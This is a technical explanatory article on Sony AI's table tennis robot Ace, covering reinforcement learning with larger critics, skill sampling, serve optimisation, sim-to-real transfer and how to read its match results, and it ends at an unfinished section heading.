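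The proof covers only critics that are weighted sums of fixed features, a memory that does not change during training, and an actor-critic algorithm other than SAC. It also compares upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error in a particular task. Lambrechts and colleagues note that another error term may be larger with a privileged critic, because the policy has to learn from scores that depend on information it does not have.

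*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) shows, however, that under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, the basic method can need practice that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. This is a worst case, and returning a ball whose position is nearly always known is probably far from it. Theorists have since begun to study policies that learn what to remember, and according to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), that work discusses several hypotheses about why privileged critics help. The theory makes Dürr's observation plausible but does not predict how much Ace should benefit.

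### Larger networks

For the 2026 matches against professionals, Sony AI enlarged both networks by widening their hidden layers. The policy roughly doubled to about 4.5 million weights, and the critic grew roughly eightfold to about 51.5 million. The number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of their width, so layers about 2.8 times as wide would be enough for an eightfold increase.

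It makes sense to give most of the extra weights to the critic. The policy has to compute its movements quickly during a rally, while a larger critic only slows down training. The critic's task may also be harder to represent. The correct score can change abruptly, because a tiny change in racket angle can turn a return that clips the edge of the table into a miss. The score also depends on which of the nine skills the policy has to play.

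Other researchers have found the same imbalance. In *SimBa* (2024), enlarging the critic generally improved SAC's performance, while enlarging the policy tended to reduce it. Wider critics also worked better than deeper ones. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports that enlarging the policy, to as many as 106 million weights, brought no large improvement while the critic stayed the same size.

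But widening a critic can make it worse. A critic's training targets depend partly on its own estimates, and the stored records change as the policy improves, so a large network can fit early errors and become unstable. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared critics of about 3, 33 and 139 million weights on simulated running tasks. Most of the ordinary networks performed much worse at the two larger sizes, especially those without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The best results came from combining a suitable architecture with a training method that keeps many connections switched off and changes which ones are active.

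Ace's new critic is between those two larger sizes, so the team probably changed more than the width. Sony AI says that it used recent methods for enlarging networks in reinforcement learning but does not name them. They could have been SimBa's residual architecture or BRO, which *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a combination of strong limits on the weights, optimistic exploration and frequent reuse of stored records. Sony AI reports that the larger networks "substantially improved" the reward in training, but it does not say by how much or how many more real balls Ace returned because of them.

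## Choosing spin, placement and serves during a match

The policy can perform nine skills, such as backspin to the right. Sony AI's project website describes a hierarchical architecture that separates decisions about what to play from the control of the joints. For each shot, a program samples a skill and passes it to the policy, which computes the stroke.

Sampling means drawing at random, and Sony AI does not give the probabilities. Sony AI also says on its website that Ace updates its strategy according to the ball's flight and spin, so the program may favour skills that suit the incoming ball, but the company does not describe a rule for this.

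### From a bank of networks to one network

In April 2025 the program sampled from a bank of different networks. Sony AI says the team needed the bank to get enough variety, but doesn't say how many networks it held or how they differed. With a bank, each network can specialize without sharing its weights with other skills. Networks trained separately also tend to pick up different habits and flaws, so an opponent who finds a weakness in one may not be able to use it on the next shot.

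The main drawback of a bank of networks is that the team would have had to retrain every network, and then check each one on the robot, each time it changed the practice shots, the reward or the physics models. Switching networks between shots can also cause trouble, because the new network has to start from whatever posture the previous one left the arm in.

The single network of 2026 removes most of this work, and every skill benefits from practice on the others. But its skills probably share flaws too. If the network misjudges deep balls to the robot's left, it will probably do so whether the program selects topspin or backspin. The nine labels also limit the variety of shots the program can select, because they specify only direction and spin. The policy determines speed and depth itself. Sony AI does not report a comparison of the bank and the single network with everything else held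 equal, so the better results of 2026 do not show which design is better.

### Skill, tactics and strategy

Peter Stone of Sony AI distinguishes between skill, which covers the movement of the joints, tactics, which include the placement and pace of a shot, and strategy, which is the plan for a whole match. He said that most of the reinforcement learning was at the level of skill, and he sees room for improvement in tactics and strategy. Bezmalinović likewise reports in *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* that Ace needs better strokes, tactics and strategy to reach world-class level.

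Michael Spranger instead told O'Brien that the goal was to win at "the level of decision-making and tactics and, to some extent, skill". Stone's account fits the published design better, because Sony AI defines the direction of a shot as a tactical choice, and Ace chooses it by random draw. Sony AI did report in its press release that Ace placed the ball more aggressively, closer to the table's edge, in the matches of December 2025 and March 2026. Better tactics could explain this, but so could better strokes, since the direction "left" does not specify how close to the sideline the ball should land.

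Random choice is useful against people because they look for patterns in an opponent's play. Miu Hirano told Sony AI that she normally reads an opponent's emotions, and attacks more when she is ahead because the opponent is discouraged. She could not do this with Ace, which "just resets" after a mistake. She also said its shots were hard to predict, but she was referring to how it stops before it hits, so her remark is little evidence of how much the random sampling helped.

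An unpredictable choice can still be a poor one. Suppose Ace can aim left or right, and the opponent can move early to cover one side. The table gives made-up probabilities that Ace wins the point in each case.

| Ace aims | Opponent covers left | Opponent covers right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 45% | 60% |
| Right | 75% | 30% |

If Ace aims at each side half the time, it wins 60 per cent of points when the opponent covers left but only 45 per cent when the opponent covers right. A good opponent will soon cover right. If Ace instead aims left three times out of four, it wins 52.5 per cent whichever side the opponent covers. The opponent cannot predict the next shot in either case, but can exploit the even split by covering right. The best proportions depend on how likely each shot is to succeed against this particular opponent. If the opponent covers left out of habit, Ace should aim right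 every time, at least until the opponent notices.

### What a learned chooser would need

Sony AI could replace the random draw with a learned choice without retraining the strokes, because the policy already accepts requests. The new program would need the opponent's position, which the camera system can already track.

The chooser would also need an estimate of how reliably the policy can play each skill against the current ball. The critic estimates something close to this, but only in training, so the team would need another network that uses only sensor readings. Real shots do not land exactly where the simulator predicts, so a chooser that always aimed near the lines would lose points by missing the table.

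The hardest requirement is an opponent to practise against. A chooser has to learn which returns win points, but single-shot practice ends before the opponent replies. Learning from the match itself would be slow. If Ace divided 180 shots evenly among nine skills, it would try each skill 20 times, and a skill that wins half its points could easily seem to win 40 or 60 per cent. A useful chooser would have to start with knowledge from many other players and adjust it during the match.

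#### A humanoid robot that learned where to aim

*From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid robot that learned to choose where to place its shots. The team trained it in three stages. It first learned to return single balls to requested landing points. Two simulated copies then played against each other so that the strokes adapted to the balls that come up in real rallies. In this stage, the landing points were drawn without regard to the opponent. Finally, the team froze the stroke network and trained a separate network to choose the landing point.

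The chooser picks one of nine regions on the opponent's side, at three depths and three widths. It decides once per stroke, when the opponent hits the ball. Its input is 21 numbers that give five recent ball positions, the positions of both players, and the last point it aimed at. The reward is 1 for winning the point and −1 for losing it, plus 0.02 for each legal return and, early in training, up to 0.02 for hitting the chosen region. The reward has no term for aiming at corners or away from the opponent. The chooser practised first against opponents that followed simple rules and then against older copies of itself.

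Dong and colleagues tested the chooser in simulation against three rule-based players, with both sides using the same frozen strokes. It won 89 per cent of points against the player that always aimed at the centre, 82 per cent against the one that aimed at random and 73 per cent against the one that always aimed as far from its opponent as possible. When the team changed only the opponent's position in the chooser's input, the chosen region tended to shift to the opposite side. It also tended to shift away from the previous target.

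The result against the random player is the most relevant to Ace because it compares choosing with sampling while the strokes stay the same. It suggests that Ace could gain a lot from a learned chooser, but I would expect a smaller gain than in these tests. The chooser had already faced the centre and random rules in training, and neither rule can learn from its opponent. The chooser also always took its most favoured region in these tests, so it made the same choice whenever the situation was the same. A professional might exploit that predictability in a way that a fixed rule cannot.

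There is little evidence from real play. The robot beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9, but the team did not play comparison games using a chooser that picks at random. The simulated ball has no spin, and the chooser retains no long-term information about its opponent, so it learns tactics but very little strategy.

Using this method for Ace would raise another problem, because Ace would train against copies of itself, which do not play like professionals. A system trained against them to choose spin, placement and serves might learn to exploit the weaknesses of a robot on rails. Sony AI would probably need simulated opponents fitted to recorded matches, and these are much harder to build than a model of a ball.

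### How Ace finds its serves

The policy does not control the serve. A server does not have to react to an opponent's shot, so the robot can play back a motion that the team planned in advance, without correcting it along the way. Serving is still difficult because the ball falls almost without spin and has to get all its speed and spin from the racket, whereas a player in a rally can use the speed of the incoming ball. The served ball must also bounce on the server's own side first, which limits how hard the robot can hit it.

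Ace serves with one arm. A feeder in the corner of the court puts a ball into a cup on the racket's handle, and the arm tosses the ball up and strikes it. The rules allow one-handed serves, which some players with physical disabilities use.

Torrente and colleagues split the planning of the strike into two parts. A search proposes up to ten numbers, including the time of contact and the racket's angle and velocity at that time. A motion planner then looks for the smoothest arm movement that puts the racket in this state to within 5 millimetres and half a degree. The joints lag behind their commands by enough to displace the racket by a few centimetres, so the planner accounts for this lag. It needs only 10 to 20 milliseconds, so the search can try many serves.

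The simulator then plays and scores each serve. If the planner finds no possible movement, the score is −10. Illegal serves get smaller penalties the closer they come to being legal: −3 if the ball bounces fewer than twice, −2 if it hits the net, and −0.5 if it bounces too close to an edge. Most combinations of the ten numbers produce no legal serve, so these graded penalties help guide the search toward one. Legal serves earn points for qualities the team can switch on or off, such as spin of a certain type, speed, a low flight or a particular landing point.

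#### From a genetic algorithm to Bayesian optimization

For the April 2025 matches, the team used a genetic algorithm to develop serves. The algorithm starts with a group of random serves, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to make the next group. It finds useful changes by chance, so it wastes many trials.

In December 2025 the team replaced it with a Bayesian optimization method called HEBO, which fits a statistical model to the serves simulated so far. The model predicts a score for any untried serve, along with an uncertainty. According to Sony AI, the search favours serves that are predicted to be competitive and are very different from those already tried. Suppose the model predicts a score of 6 for a serve much like many earlier ones, and 5, give or take 3, for an unusual one. The unusual serve may be worth simulating first, because it could score 8, and even a bad result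 would improve the model.

Torrente and colleagues ran HEBO and the genetic algorithm 200 times each on the same task, with 70 rounds of 20 serves in each run. HEBO's final average score was 15 per cent higher than the genetic algorithm's. HEBO failed to find any legal serve in 4 runs, compared with 11 for the genetic algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. The team kept most of the genetic algorithm's default settings, so a better-tuned version might have scored closer to HEBO. The team also adjusted HEBO, drawing a quarter of its candidates at random because it tended to stay near serves that already scored well.

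#### Varied tosses

Vibration and air currents make the robot's tosses vary even when the commands are identical. Over 15 repeats of one toss, the ball's position after 0.7 seconds varied by about 1 centimetre in every direction. In April 2025 the search used only the average path of each toss. From November 2025 it tested every serve on several recorded tosses and averaged the scores.

This changes which serves are chosen. Suppose one serve scores 9 on three of five tosses but hits the net on the other two, scoring −2 each time, while a safer serve scores 7 on three and 6 on two. If the average toss resembles the first three, the old method would choose the risky serve. Averaging the scores over all five tosses favors the safer serve, at 6.6 to 4.6.

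Sony AI says this greatly reduced the number of serves that failed on the real robot, but gives no before-and-after figures. In a later test by Torrente and colleagues, 54 of 100 serves worked on the robot without adjustment. In 16 of the 46 failures, the ball strayed outside the range of the recorded tosses, possibly because the moving racket stirred up the air. Averaging over recorded tosses does not help in those cases.

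### Building and using the serve library

Expert players try to return the serves that work on the robot, and the team adds the sufficiently difficult ones to a library for official matches. Torrente and colleagues report how the library changed and what share of serves opponents failed to return.

| Matches | Main change | Serves from right / left | Direct points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Genetic algorithm, average toss | 15 / 0 | 11% of 177 |
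| November 2025 | Varied tosses, both sides | 10 / 4 | 9% of 102 |
| December 2025 | Bayesian optimization | 11 / 5 | 8% of 171 |
| February 2026 | Higher limits on joint acceleration | 12 / 5 | 1.6% of 125 |
| March 2026 | Priority to sidespin and topspin | 13 / 8 | 21% of 109 |
| April 2026 | None listed | 12 / 10 | 20% of 40 |

The better search did not immediately bring more direct points. In February 2026 the robot's serves had more spin than those of the professionals it played, but only 2 of 125 won the point directly. The simulator can score spin and speed, which are evidently an imperfect guide to how hard a serve is for a person to return. The rate of direct points jumped in March, when the team gave priority to sidespin and topspin and replaced serves that tended to lead to points for the opponent. The opponents changed from one date to the next, so it is hard to say how much of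 the jump came from the serves. The April figure comes from 40 serves to one player, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 35 per cent.

The table also shows fewer serves from the left than from the right in every library, although Sony AI states that the team mirrored all serves so that Ace could serve from both sides. A mirrored serve works as well as the original in an ideal simulator, but the real arm may toss and vibrate differently on each side, so some mirrored serves may have failed the tests or been removed later.

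During a match, a fixed rule picks the next serve. The team groups the serves by type and amount of spin, and the program takes the least-used serve from a different group than the last serve. This stops the opponent from getting used to any one serve. Hirano faced 40 serves from a library of 22, so she saw each about twice on average. However, an opponent who works out the rule knows that the next serve will not have the same kind of spin as the last. The program also does not consider how well the opponent has handled each serve.

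Removing losing serves between tournaments is the closest Ace comes to learning a strategy from results. But this method relies on averages over past opponents and treats the serve largely separately from the rally. Human players often serve to get a return they can attack, whereas Ace's serve ends with the arm in the policy's neutral position, and the next skill comes from the sampler. Torrente and colleagues suggest developing serves together with the rally controller so that the robot could plan beyond the serve.

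## Moving the policy from simulation to the robot

Sony AI trained the policy for Ace's official matches only in the simulator, then ran it on the robot without changing its weights, which engineers call **zero-shot transfer**. Sony AI reports this in the *Nature* article, and Conti and colleagues report the same for later policies. Mukai and colleagues state that the team did not need to train on the real hardware. Real matches influenced the policy only through the simulator and the practice shots.

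Sony AI, which built Ace, directly contradicts the report of "on-robot fine-tuning" in AI Daylee's *Sony AI's Ace robot beats pros at table tennis using sim-to-real RL* (2026), a news brief with a disclaimer that it is AI-generated. There is therefore no good reason to believe the fine-tuning claim. The brief also gives Ace six event cameras, when the robot has three.

### What the simulator had to get right

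Dürr told Sony AI that success depended on understanding both the physics of table tennis and how the robot moves in response to commands. If the simulated ball physics were inaccurate, the policy would prepare for the wrong bounce or hit returns that miss the table. If the simulated arm responded faster than the real one, the real racket would arrive late. The policy also trained on realistic sensor readings. Without them, it would rely too heavily on the cameras and swing at where the ball had been some milliseconds earlier.

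Sony AI's pages and June papers do not report any test that deliberately worsened one of these conditions and counted the real robot's returns, but Google DeepMind ran such tests on an older, slower table tennis robot. In *Robotic Table Tennis* (2023), D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues trained ten policies for each simulator setting and kept those that did almost perfectly in simulation. They then ran each of these on the real robot, without further training, for three rounds of 50 balls from a launcher. The robot earned one point for touching a ball and another for landing it on the far side, so a perfect average is 2 points per ball.

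| Change to the simulator | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|
| None | Average score 1.83 |
| All delays halved | Average score 1.33 |
| Random error in ball position doubled to ±8 cm | Little change |
| Constant 4 cm offset added to ball position | Score down 36% |
| Ball restitution raised by 2% | Score down 25% |
| Table restitution raised by 8% | Score down 36% |
| Table restitution held fixed instead of varied | Score down 14% |

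These drops understate the decline in performance, because a policy still earns its first point for touching the ball, even if the return misses the table. With the 4-centimetre offset, about 80 per cent fewer balls landed on the table.

#### Sensor delay and noise

Google's robot received ball positions about 40 milliseconds late, and its arm took another 71 milliseconds to carry out a command. If the simulator used only half of each delay, it would leave out about 55 milliseconds, in which an amateur's ball travels almost 40 centimetres. Ace's total delay is much shorter, so the same mistake would misplace a ball moving at 20 m/s by only 20 centimetres. Fast hardware therefore makes the delay easier to simulate and gives the robot more time to react.

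Random noise did little harm because errors in different directions largely cancel over several readings, but a constant offset does not cancel. Ace has at least one harmful error of this second kind, because its live spin network tends to underestimate high spin. If the simulator added only random errors to the spin, the policy would mistake a heavy topspin ball for a lighter one and leave the racket too open. Sony AI says that the policy learned from realistic sensor inputs, but does not say whether those inputs included this underestimate.

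In the system that Hu and colleagues describe, the software restarts its running average of the ball's spin at every contact, so the estimate is least reliable just after the opponent's stroke. If the simulator supplied a reliable estimate immediately after the stroke, the policy would learn to commit to its own stroke too early.

#### Ball physics

For a ball that lands at 6 m/s, the old constant for table restitution and Sony's June 2026 formula differ by about 8 per cent. On Google's robot, an error of that size reduced the score by more than a third.

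More surprisingly, D'Ambrosio and colleagues found in the same tests that transfer was worse with measured values for key physical parameters, including restitution, than with tuned ones. Their simulator did not model spin properly, and they suspect that the tuned values compensated for this on the launcher's balls. Two such errors can cancel out on the balls a team tests with but not on others, which is a particular danger in a competitive game because an opponent will look for those other balls. Ace's developers could avoid this problem because they measured and simulated spin.

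#### A robot that moves as commanded

No arm follows its commands exactly. Mukai and colleagues fitted a small model to each of Ace's eight joints, which in its simplest form relates the joint's position y to the commanded position u:

T² y″ + 2ζT y′ + y = u(t − τ) + T_z u′(t − τ)

Here τ is a pure delay, T sets how quickly the joint responds, ζ is the damping, and T_z makes the joint respond more strongly to a moving command. If the command moves at a steady speed, the joint follows it with a lag of 2ζT − T_z + τ. For the second rotating joint, the fitted values are T = 1.5 milliseconds, ζ = 1, T_z = 0 and τ = 1 millisecond. These values give a lag of 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4 milliseconds, which matches the team's measurement.

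When Ace swung the racket at full speed (22 m/s), it trailed its commanded position by up to 12.8 centimetres, a lag of just under 6 milliseconds. A policy trained on a simulated arm without this lag would bring the real racket to the ball late by the same amount of time.

With the joint models in the simulator, the policy can learn to start its swing earlier. The models' average error at the racket was 0.56 millimetres and 0.0009 radians, well within the team's targets of 4 millimetres and 0.003 radians. The third rotating joint was the hardest to model, with a largest error of 0.0087 radians and a typical error of about a tenth of that.

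Such simple formulas work because Ace has stiff, geared motors and the team could treat each joint as independent. For robots driven by artificial muscles, *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* models the actuators with neural networks instead.

### How transfer fails

Most of the failures Sony AI describes involve very hard shots. One cause was that the simulator overestimated drag on fast balls. Suppose a smash leaves the opponent's racket at 25 m/s, and the drag coefficient is 0.4 in reality but 0.5 in the simulator. After 0.15 seconds, the real ball is about 12 centimetres ahead of the simulated one and will reach the racket about 7 milliseconds sooner. The policy can correct some of this during the swing because it keeps receiving new measurements, but it was trained on balls that slow down more than real ones, so it will tend to be late.

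The same error affects the robot's own shots. If Ace hits a ball at 19.6 m/s, its top speed in the *Nature* article, the real ball flies about 12 centimetres further in 0.2 seconds than the simulated one. A shot that lands near the end line in simulation would then miss the table. Dürr told Sony AI that a shot can land on the table in simulation, but "in reality, it flies too far". He said in April 2026 that the team was still working on the problem.

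Sony AI does not say what causes the long returns. Overestimated drag is a good candidate because it makes every hard shot go long. The racket model is less likely to cause such a consistent error. Conti and colleagues found that the 2011 racket model made simulated returns too fast, which would make real ones fall short, while the errors of the model behind the *Nature* article were more evenly spread in both directions. Evenly spread errors would send some balls long and others into the net.

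Uncertainty about the racket adds to the scatter. The joint models' average error of 0.56 millimetres was measured against sensors at the motors, which cannot detect bending further along the arm. Conti and colleagues estimate that manufacturing tolerances, calibration errors and bending can put the real racket off by about 8 millimetres in position, 0.2 m/s in velocity and 0.7 degrees in angle. The position and angle errors are roughly 14 times as large as those of the joint models.

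A rough calculation shows what each of these does to a return:

- **Angle.** If the ball's direction changes by the same 0.7 degrees, and the ball comes down at a slope of one in four after 3.4 metres, it lands about 16 centimetres off.
- **Speed.** In a hard hit, an extra 0.2 m/s of racket speed adds about 0.3 m/s to the ball. Over 0.3 seconds, that is 10 centimetres.
- **Position.** On a racket turning at 20 rad/s, a point 8 millimetres from the intended one moves up to 0.16 m/s faster or slower, which shifts the landing point by up to 8 centimetres.

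Some of the error in the racket angle probably cancels out, because the team fitted the racket model to contacts recorded with the same motor sensors. If the real racket is always tilted slightly further back than the sensors indicate, the recorded balls leave higher than the formula predicts. The fitted correction then raises the simulated balls too, and the policy learns to compensate. Bending is harder to correct this way because it changes with the arm's acceleration, which the correction network does not receive as an input.

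*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) reports the same symptom in Google's robots. Their policies typically returned more than 80 per cent of balls in simulation but fewer in reality, and often hit the ball just past the end of the table. One reason was that the simulator needed very different damping values for topspin and backspin to match real contacts with the rubber, so policies trained with the wrong value transferred badly on topspin.

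To help the policies return heavier topspin, Sony AI trained them further in simulation with the topspin value, with rewards for sending the ball over the net at a certain height and for a certain joint angle at contact. For policies that still failed, it added a small network that rescales and shifts the policy's commands, and trained that network on topspin balls only. The robot could still return backspin afterward.

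### Other ways to close the gap

Sony AI put most of its effort into making the simulator accurate. Other researchers have accepted a less accurate simulator and tried to train a policy that would work despite its errors.

#### Varying the simulator's settings

In domain randomization, the simulator picks new random values for some of its settings in each episode. The table might be a little bouncier in one episode and the camera delay a little longer in the next. The policy has to learn strokes that work across the whole range, which ideally includes the real values. Without random variation in the table's restitution, the score on Google's robot fell by 14 per cent (last row of the table above).

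Varying a physical setting in simulation should work better if the policy can observe that setting. If the table is bouncier than usual, the policy can observe the ball rising higher and adjust its swing. It cannot observe how springy the rubber is until the ball has left the racket, which is too late to adjust. If the springiness varies, the policy's best option is to aim well inside the lines and well above the net. Such shots help keep a friendly rally going, but they are easy for a professional to attack. Sony AI's pages and June papers do not specify whether the team varied physical settings when it trained Ace.

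#### Training on the robot, and alternating with simulation

A policy can also continue training on the real robot, which avoids errors in the simulated physics, but it gets far less practice there. D'Ambrosio and colleagues' 2023 policies each practised on about 60 million simulated balls, whereas six hours of real play at one ball a second would provide 21,600.

Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues at Google (2022) tested this kind of fine-tuning with people in *i-Sim2Real*, aiming for a robot that could keep up long cooperative rallies. To simulate the balls people hit to the robot, they needed recordings of people playing with it, but nobody could play with it until it could return balls. They therefore started by recording a person hitting balls across the table without the robot. They described the range of positions, speeds and landing points with 16 numbers and trained a policy in simulation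 on balls drawn from that range. The policy then continued training on the real robot with the same person, and the researchers used the new recordings to update the 16 numbers for another round of simulation. They completed three rounds for each of five players, four of whom were co-authors.

The robot averaged 22 hits per rally, with a best of 150. Abeyruwan and colleagues compared this alternating method with a single round of simulation followed by the same total amount of real training. With the alternating method, rallies were about 70 per cent longer for beginners and 175 per cent longer for intermediate players. For the one advanced player, the single round worked much better. The researchers could not fully explain this, but they noted that the rallies had become fast and had a lot of topspin, which their simulator did not model.

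When the policies played with people they had not trained with, those from the alternating method kept about 70 per cent of their rally length, while those from the single round kept about 30 per cent. Fine-tuning with one person had evidently fitted the policies to that person's habits, which would be a serious weakness in a robot that has to face a new opponent in each match.

Abeyruwan and colleagues also trained some policies in simulation on ball data from late in the alternating process, then gave them only 35 per cent of the real-world training. With beginners and intermediate players, these policies did about as well as those that had gone through every round, so most of the benefit of alternating came from knowing which balls people hit. More rounds of simulation did not close the gap between simulated and real physics, and rallies became noticeably shorter each time a policy returned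 from the simulator to the robot.

By 2024 the Google team had stopped fine-tuning on the robot but still recorded balls from real play. D'Ambrosio and colleagues explain that an earlier policy had needed six hours of real training to cooperate with a single person, which was too slow for a robot with many skills and opponents. They trained only in simulation, let people play the robot, added the new balls to the practice set and trained again. Seven cycles over three months, with more than 50 opponents, raised the number of recorded rally balls from about 2,600 to 14,200. Performance was still improving when they stopped. Sony AI retrains Ace on new match data in much the same way.

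The 2024 robot also used real play to correct its choice of strokes. It had 17 policies, and a program chose among them using tables of how well each had done in simulation. The team updated the tables with results from 91 to 257 real balls per policy. During a match, the program also came to favour the policies that were landing the ball. This adapted the robot's play without changing any policy's weights. Ace chooses skills at random without any such correction, so it will keep playing a skill that transfers badly to the real robot.

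#### Why Ace could use soft actor-critic

Google's experience makes Sony's choice of algorithm somewhat surprising. In 2022, Abeyruwan and colleagues tried soft actor-critic and two other reinforcement learning methods, and none transferred well to their robot. Their own method, which makes random changes to the policy's weights and moves towards those that score better, was the only one that did. D'Ambrosio and colleagues reported in 2024 that soft actor-critic produced noticeably jerkier movements. They suspected that their method transferred better because its movements were smoother, and perhaps because it adapted less to quirks of the simulator.

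Ace's design probably reduces both problems. A faster program fills in the positions between the policy's commands, so a sudden change in the policy's output need not jerk the arm. The simulation's ball and joint models are also more accurate, so the policy has fewer simulation errors to exploit. Sony AI's pages and June papers do not compare algorithms on the robot, so this explanation is untested.

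### Replacing the simulator's forecasts

In June 2026, Bi and colleagues described a different approach, called Swap Predictor at Deployment, which corrects the information the policy receives and leaves the simulator and the policy unchanged. The April 2026 *Nature* article did not use this method, since its policy received no forecasts that the team could have swapped.

Bi and colleagues' policy receives forecasts of the ball's motion. In training, these forecasts are always right because they come from the same formulas that move the simulated ball, and the policy learns which swing suits a ball that will be at a certain place with a certain velocity and spin. This knowledge is still useful on a real table, but the forecasts become inaccurate because a real ball does not follow the simulator's formulas exactly. If a more accurate program supplies the forecasts, the policy should again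 choose suitable swings without retraining.

That program is a transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input to combine for each part of its output. It receives the last 12 measurements of the ball's position and spin, covering about 60 milliseconds, and predicts 60 future ball states, from 5 to 300 milliseconds ahead. It predicts them all at once, so an error in one does not carry over into the next.

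The network learned entirely from the trajectories of real balls and contains no formulas for flight or bounce. Bi and colleagues recorded about 50,000 trajectories from matches between players of amateur to professional level, and about 55,000 from a ball cannon with varied settings. On the test trajectories, the network had lower average errors than a physics-based method and two other types of neural network when forecasting 100 to 300 milliseconds ahead.

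#### The test on real balls

Bi and colleagues first tested the idea by moving policies between simulators with different drag and restitution. Correct forecasts raised the return rate in every case. For the main test, they recorded 200 rally shots by professional-level players, 200 by university-level players and 100 serves from both groups. They replayed each ball to two versions of a policy trained in simulation, one with shorter forecasts and one with longer forecasts. Each version received every ball twice, once with forecasts from the simulator's physics and once with forecasts from the transformer.

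| Balls | Forecasts (ms ahead) | Simulator's physics: hits / returns | Transformer: hits / returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 professional shots | 115–125 | 136 / 81 | 170 / 117 |
| 200 university shots | 115–125 | 154 / 80 | 195 / 146 |
| 100 serves | 115–125 | 98 / 68 | 98 / 76 |
| 200 professional shots | 170–180 | 114 / 75 | 164 / 92 |
| 200 university shots | 170–180 | 137 / 86 | 187 / 125 |
| 100 serves | 170–180 | 96 / 67 | 97 / 68 |

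With the shorter forecasts, the return rate rose from about 40 to 58 per cent on professional shots and from 40 to 73 per cent on university shots. These gains are far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gain on serves could be.

The longer forecasts gave weaker results. The transformer added 17 returns on professional shots instead of 36, 39 on university shots instead of 66, and one on serves. On professional shots, the policy with the transformer still hit 164 balls, almost as many as before, but it returned 25 fewer. The racket was evidently reaching the ball but meeting it less accurately. Less accurate forecasts would be expected to have this effect, because a small error in position still allows a hit but can ruin the return.

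With the transformer, the successful returns were also typically faster, had more spin and crossed the net lower. For the rally shots with the shorter forecasts, the classifier's estimate of the chance of winning the point roughly doubled, but no opponent tried to return these balls.

#### What the baseline leaves out

The simulator in this comparison was much cruder than Ace's. It fixed the drag coefficient at 0.4 and the table restitution at 0.9, whereas Conti and colleagues let both vary, with drag coefficients mostly between 0.45 and 0.55. The test shows that a network trained on real balls can compensate for a poor simulator. The network would probably add less to Sony's tuned models, but the test did not measure how much.

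Drag alone is unlikely to explain the baseline's failures. For a ball at 12.5 m/s, using a drag coefficient of 0.4 instead of 0.47 shifts the forecast by only about 2 centimetres after 120 milliseconds. How the simulator models spin may matter more. If it also used an older, constant Magnus coefficient, the forecast for a ball with 250 rad/s of topspin would be off by about 5 centimetres after 120 milliseconds and 11 after 175. The physics forecasts also depend on an estimate of the ball's current state, and errors in that estimate grow over time. Bi and colleagues do not separate these causes, so some of the transformer's advantage may come from handling noisy measurements better.

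The test also covers only half of the transfer problem, because a recorded ball cannot respond to a new stroke and its path after the hit has to be simulated. The counts therefore reflect real incoming balls but not the real rubber or the bending of the real arm. Conti and colleagues consider racket contact the main source of error in where returns land. Better forecasts cannot correct a return that leaves the real racket too fast or too high. Bi and colleagues used the transformer on a physical arm in rallies with people, but they do not report how many balls it returned with and without the swap.

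Training on perfect forecasts may have made the policy less robust, because it never had to learn to handle errors in them. The match policy, by contrast, trained on noisy readings and could learn how much to rely on each one. Training with forecast errors as large as the transformer's might help, especially at 170 to 180 milliseconds, where those errors are larger.

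## Judging the training by match results

Sony AI judged Ace mainly by matches against people. A match result depends on the serves, the cameras and the arm as well as the policy, so it measures the training only roughly. But a good opponent looks for the shots that the policy plays badly, which a ball launcher cannot do.

A game in table tennis goes to 11 points, and a match consists of several games. Accounts of Ace often mix up the two. Sony AI says Ace won its "first game" against a professional in December 2025, but that was its first match win against one, and it had already won a game against a professional in April. Bezmalinović reports that Ace won one of seven "matches" against professionals in April 2025, but these were seven games played over two matches.

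### April 2025

Ace won three of its five matches against elite players. It lost both matches against the professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, but took one game, as Nature Asia notes. According to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*, Ace won 7 of 13 games against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals. These totals imply that the elite matches were best of three games and the professional matches best of five, since Ace lost six games in the two professional matches.

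Five matches are far too few to measure how good Ace was. With three wins in five, the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true win rates that fit the result, runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. A robot that beats such players only one time in five would still win at least three of five matches about 6 per cent of the time, and one that beats them nine times in ten would win three or fewer about 8 per cent of the time. Counting games instead of matches gives an interval of about 25 to 81 per cent, but this is too narrow because games in the same match share an opponent and a day. The two defeats by professionals are even weaker evidence of how good Ace was.

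Individual shots provide more data than matches do. Sony AI reports that Ace returned over 75 per cent of balls with spins of up to 450 rad/s, far more spin than earlier robots had handled in competition. This is good evidence that the policy learned to deal with spin. An opponent could still win points, though, because a robot that returned exactly 75 per cent of balls would return four in a row only about a third of the time.

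Ace also won points with many types of spin and did not rely on faster shots, according to Nature Asia. This suggests that the variety the team trained for in simulation carried over to the real table, though neither Nature Asia nor Sony AI's press release gives a count of points by type of spin.

Sony AI also cites Ace's quick reactions when the ball clipped the net as a sign that the approach generalizes to events that are rare and hard to simulate. This is plausible because the policy responds to the latest measurements, and a ball that drops off the net may produce measurements much like those of a slow ball from training. But the reactions depend on fast cameras as well as on training, and Sony AI does not say how many such balls Ace missed.

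O'Brien reports that Kinjiro Nakamura, who played at the 1992 Olympics, said he hadn't thought one of Ace's shots was possible, and that a human might now be able to do it too. One might expect a policy that did not copy human strokes to produce a stroke that an Olympian has never seen.

### December 2025 to April 2026

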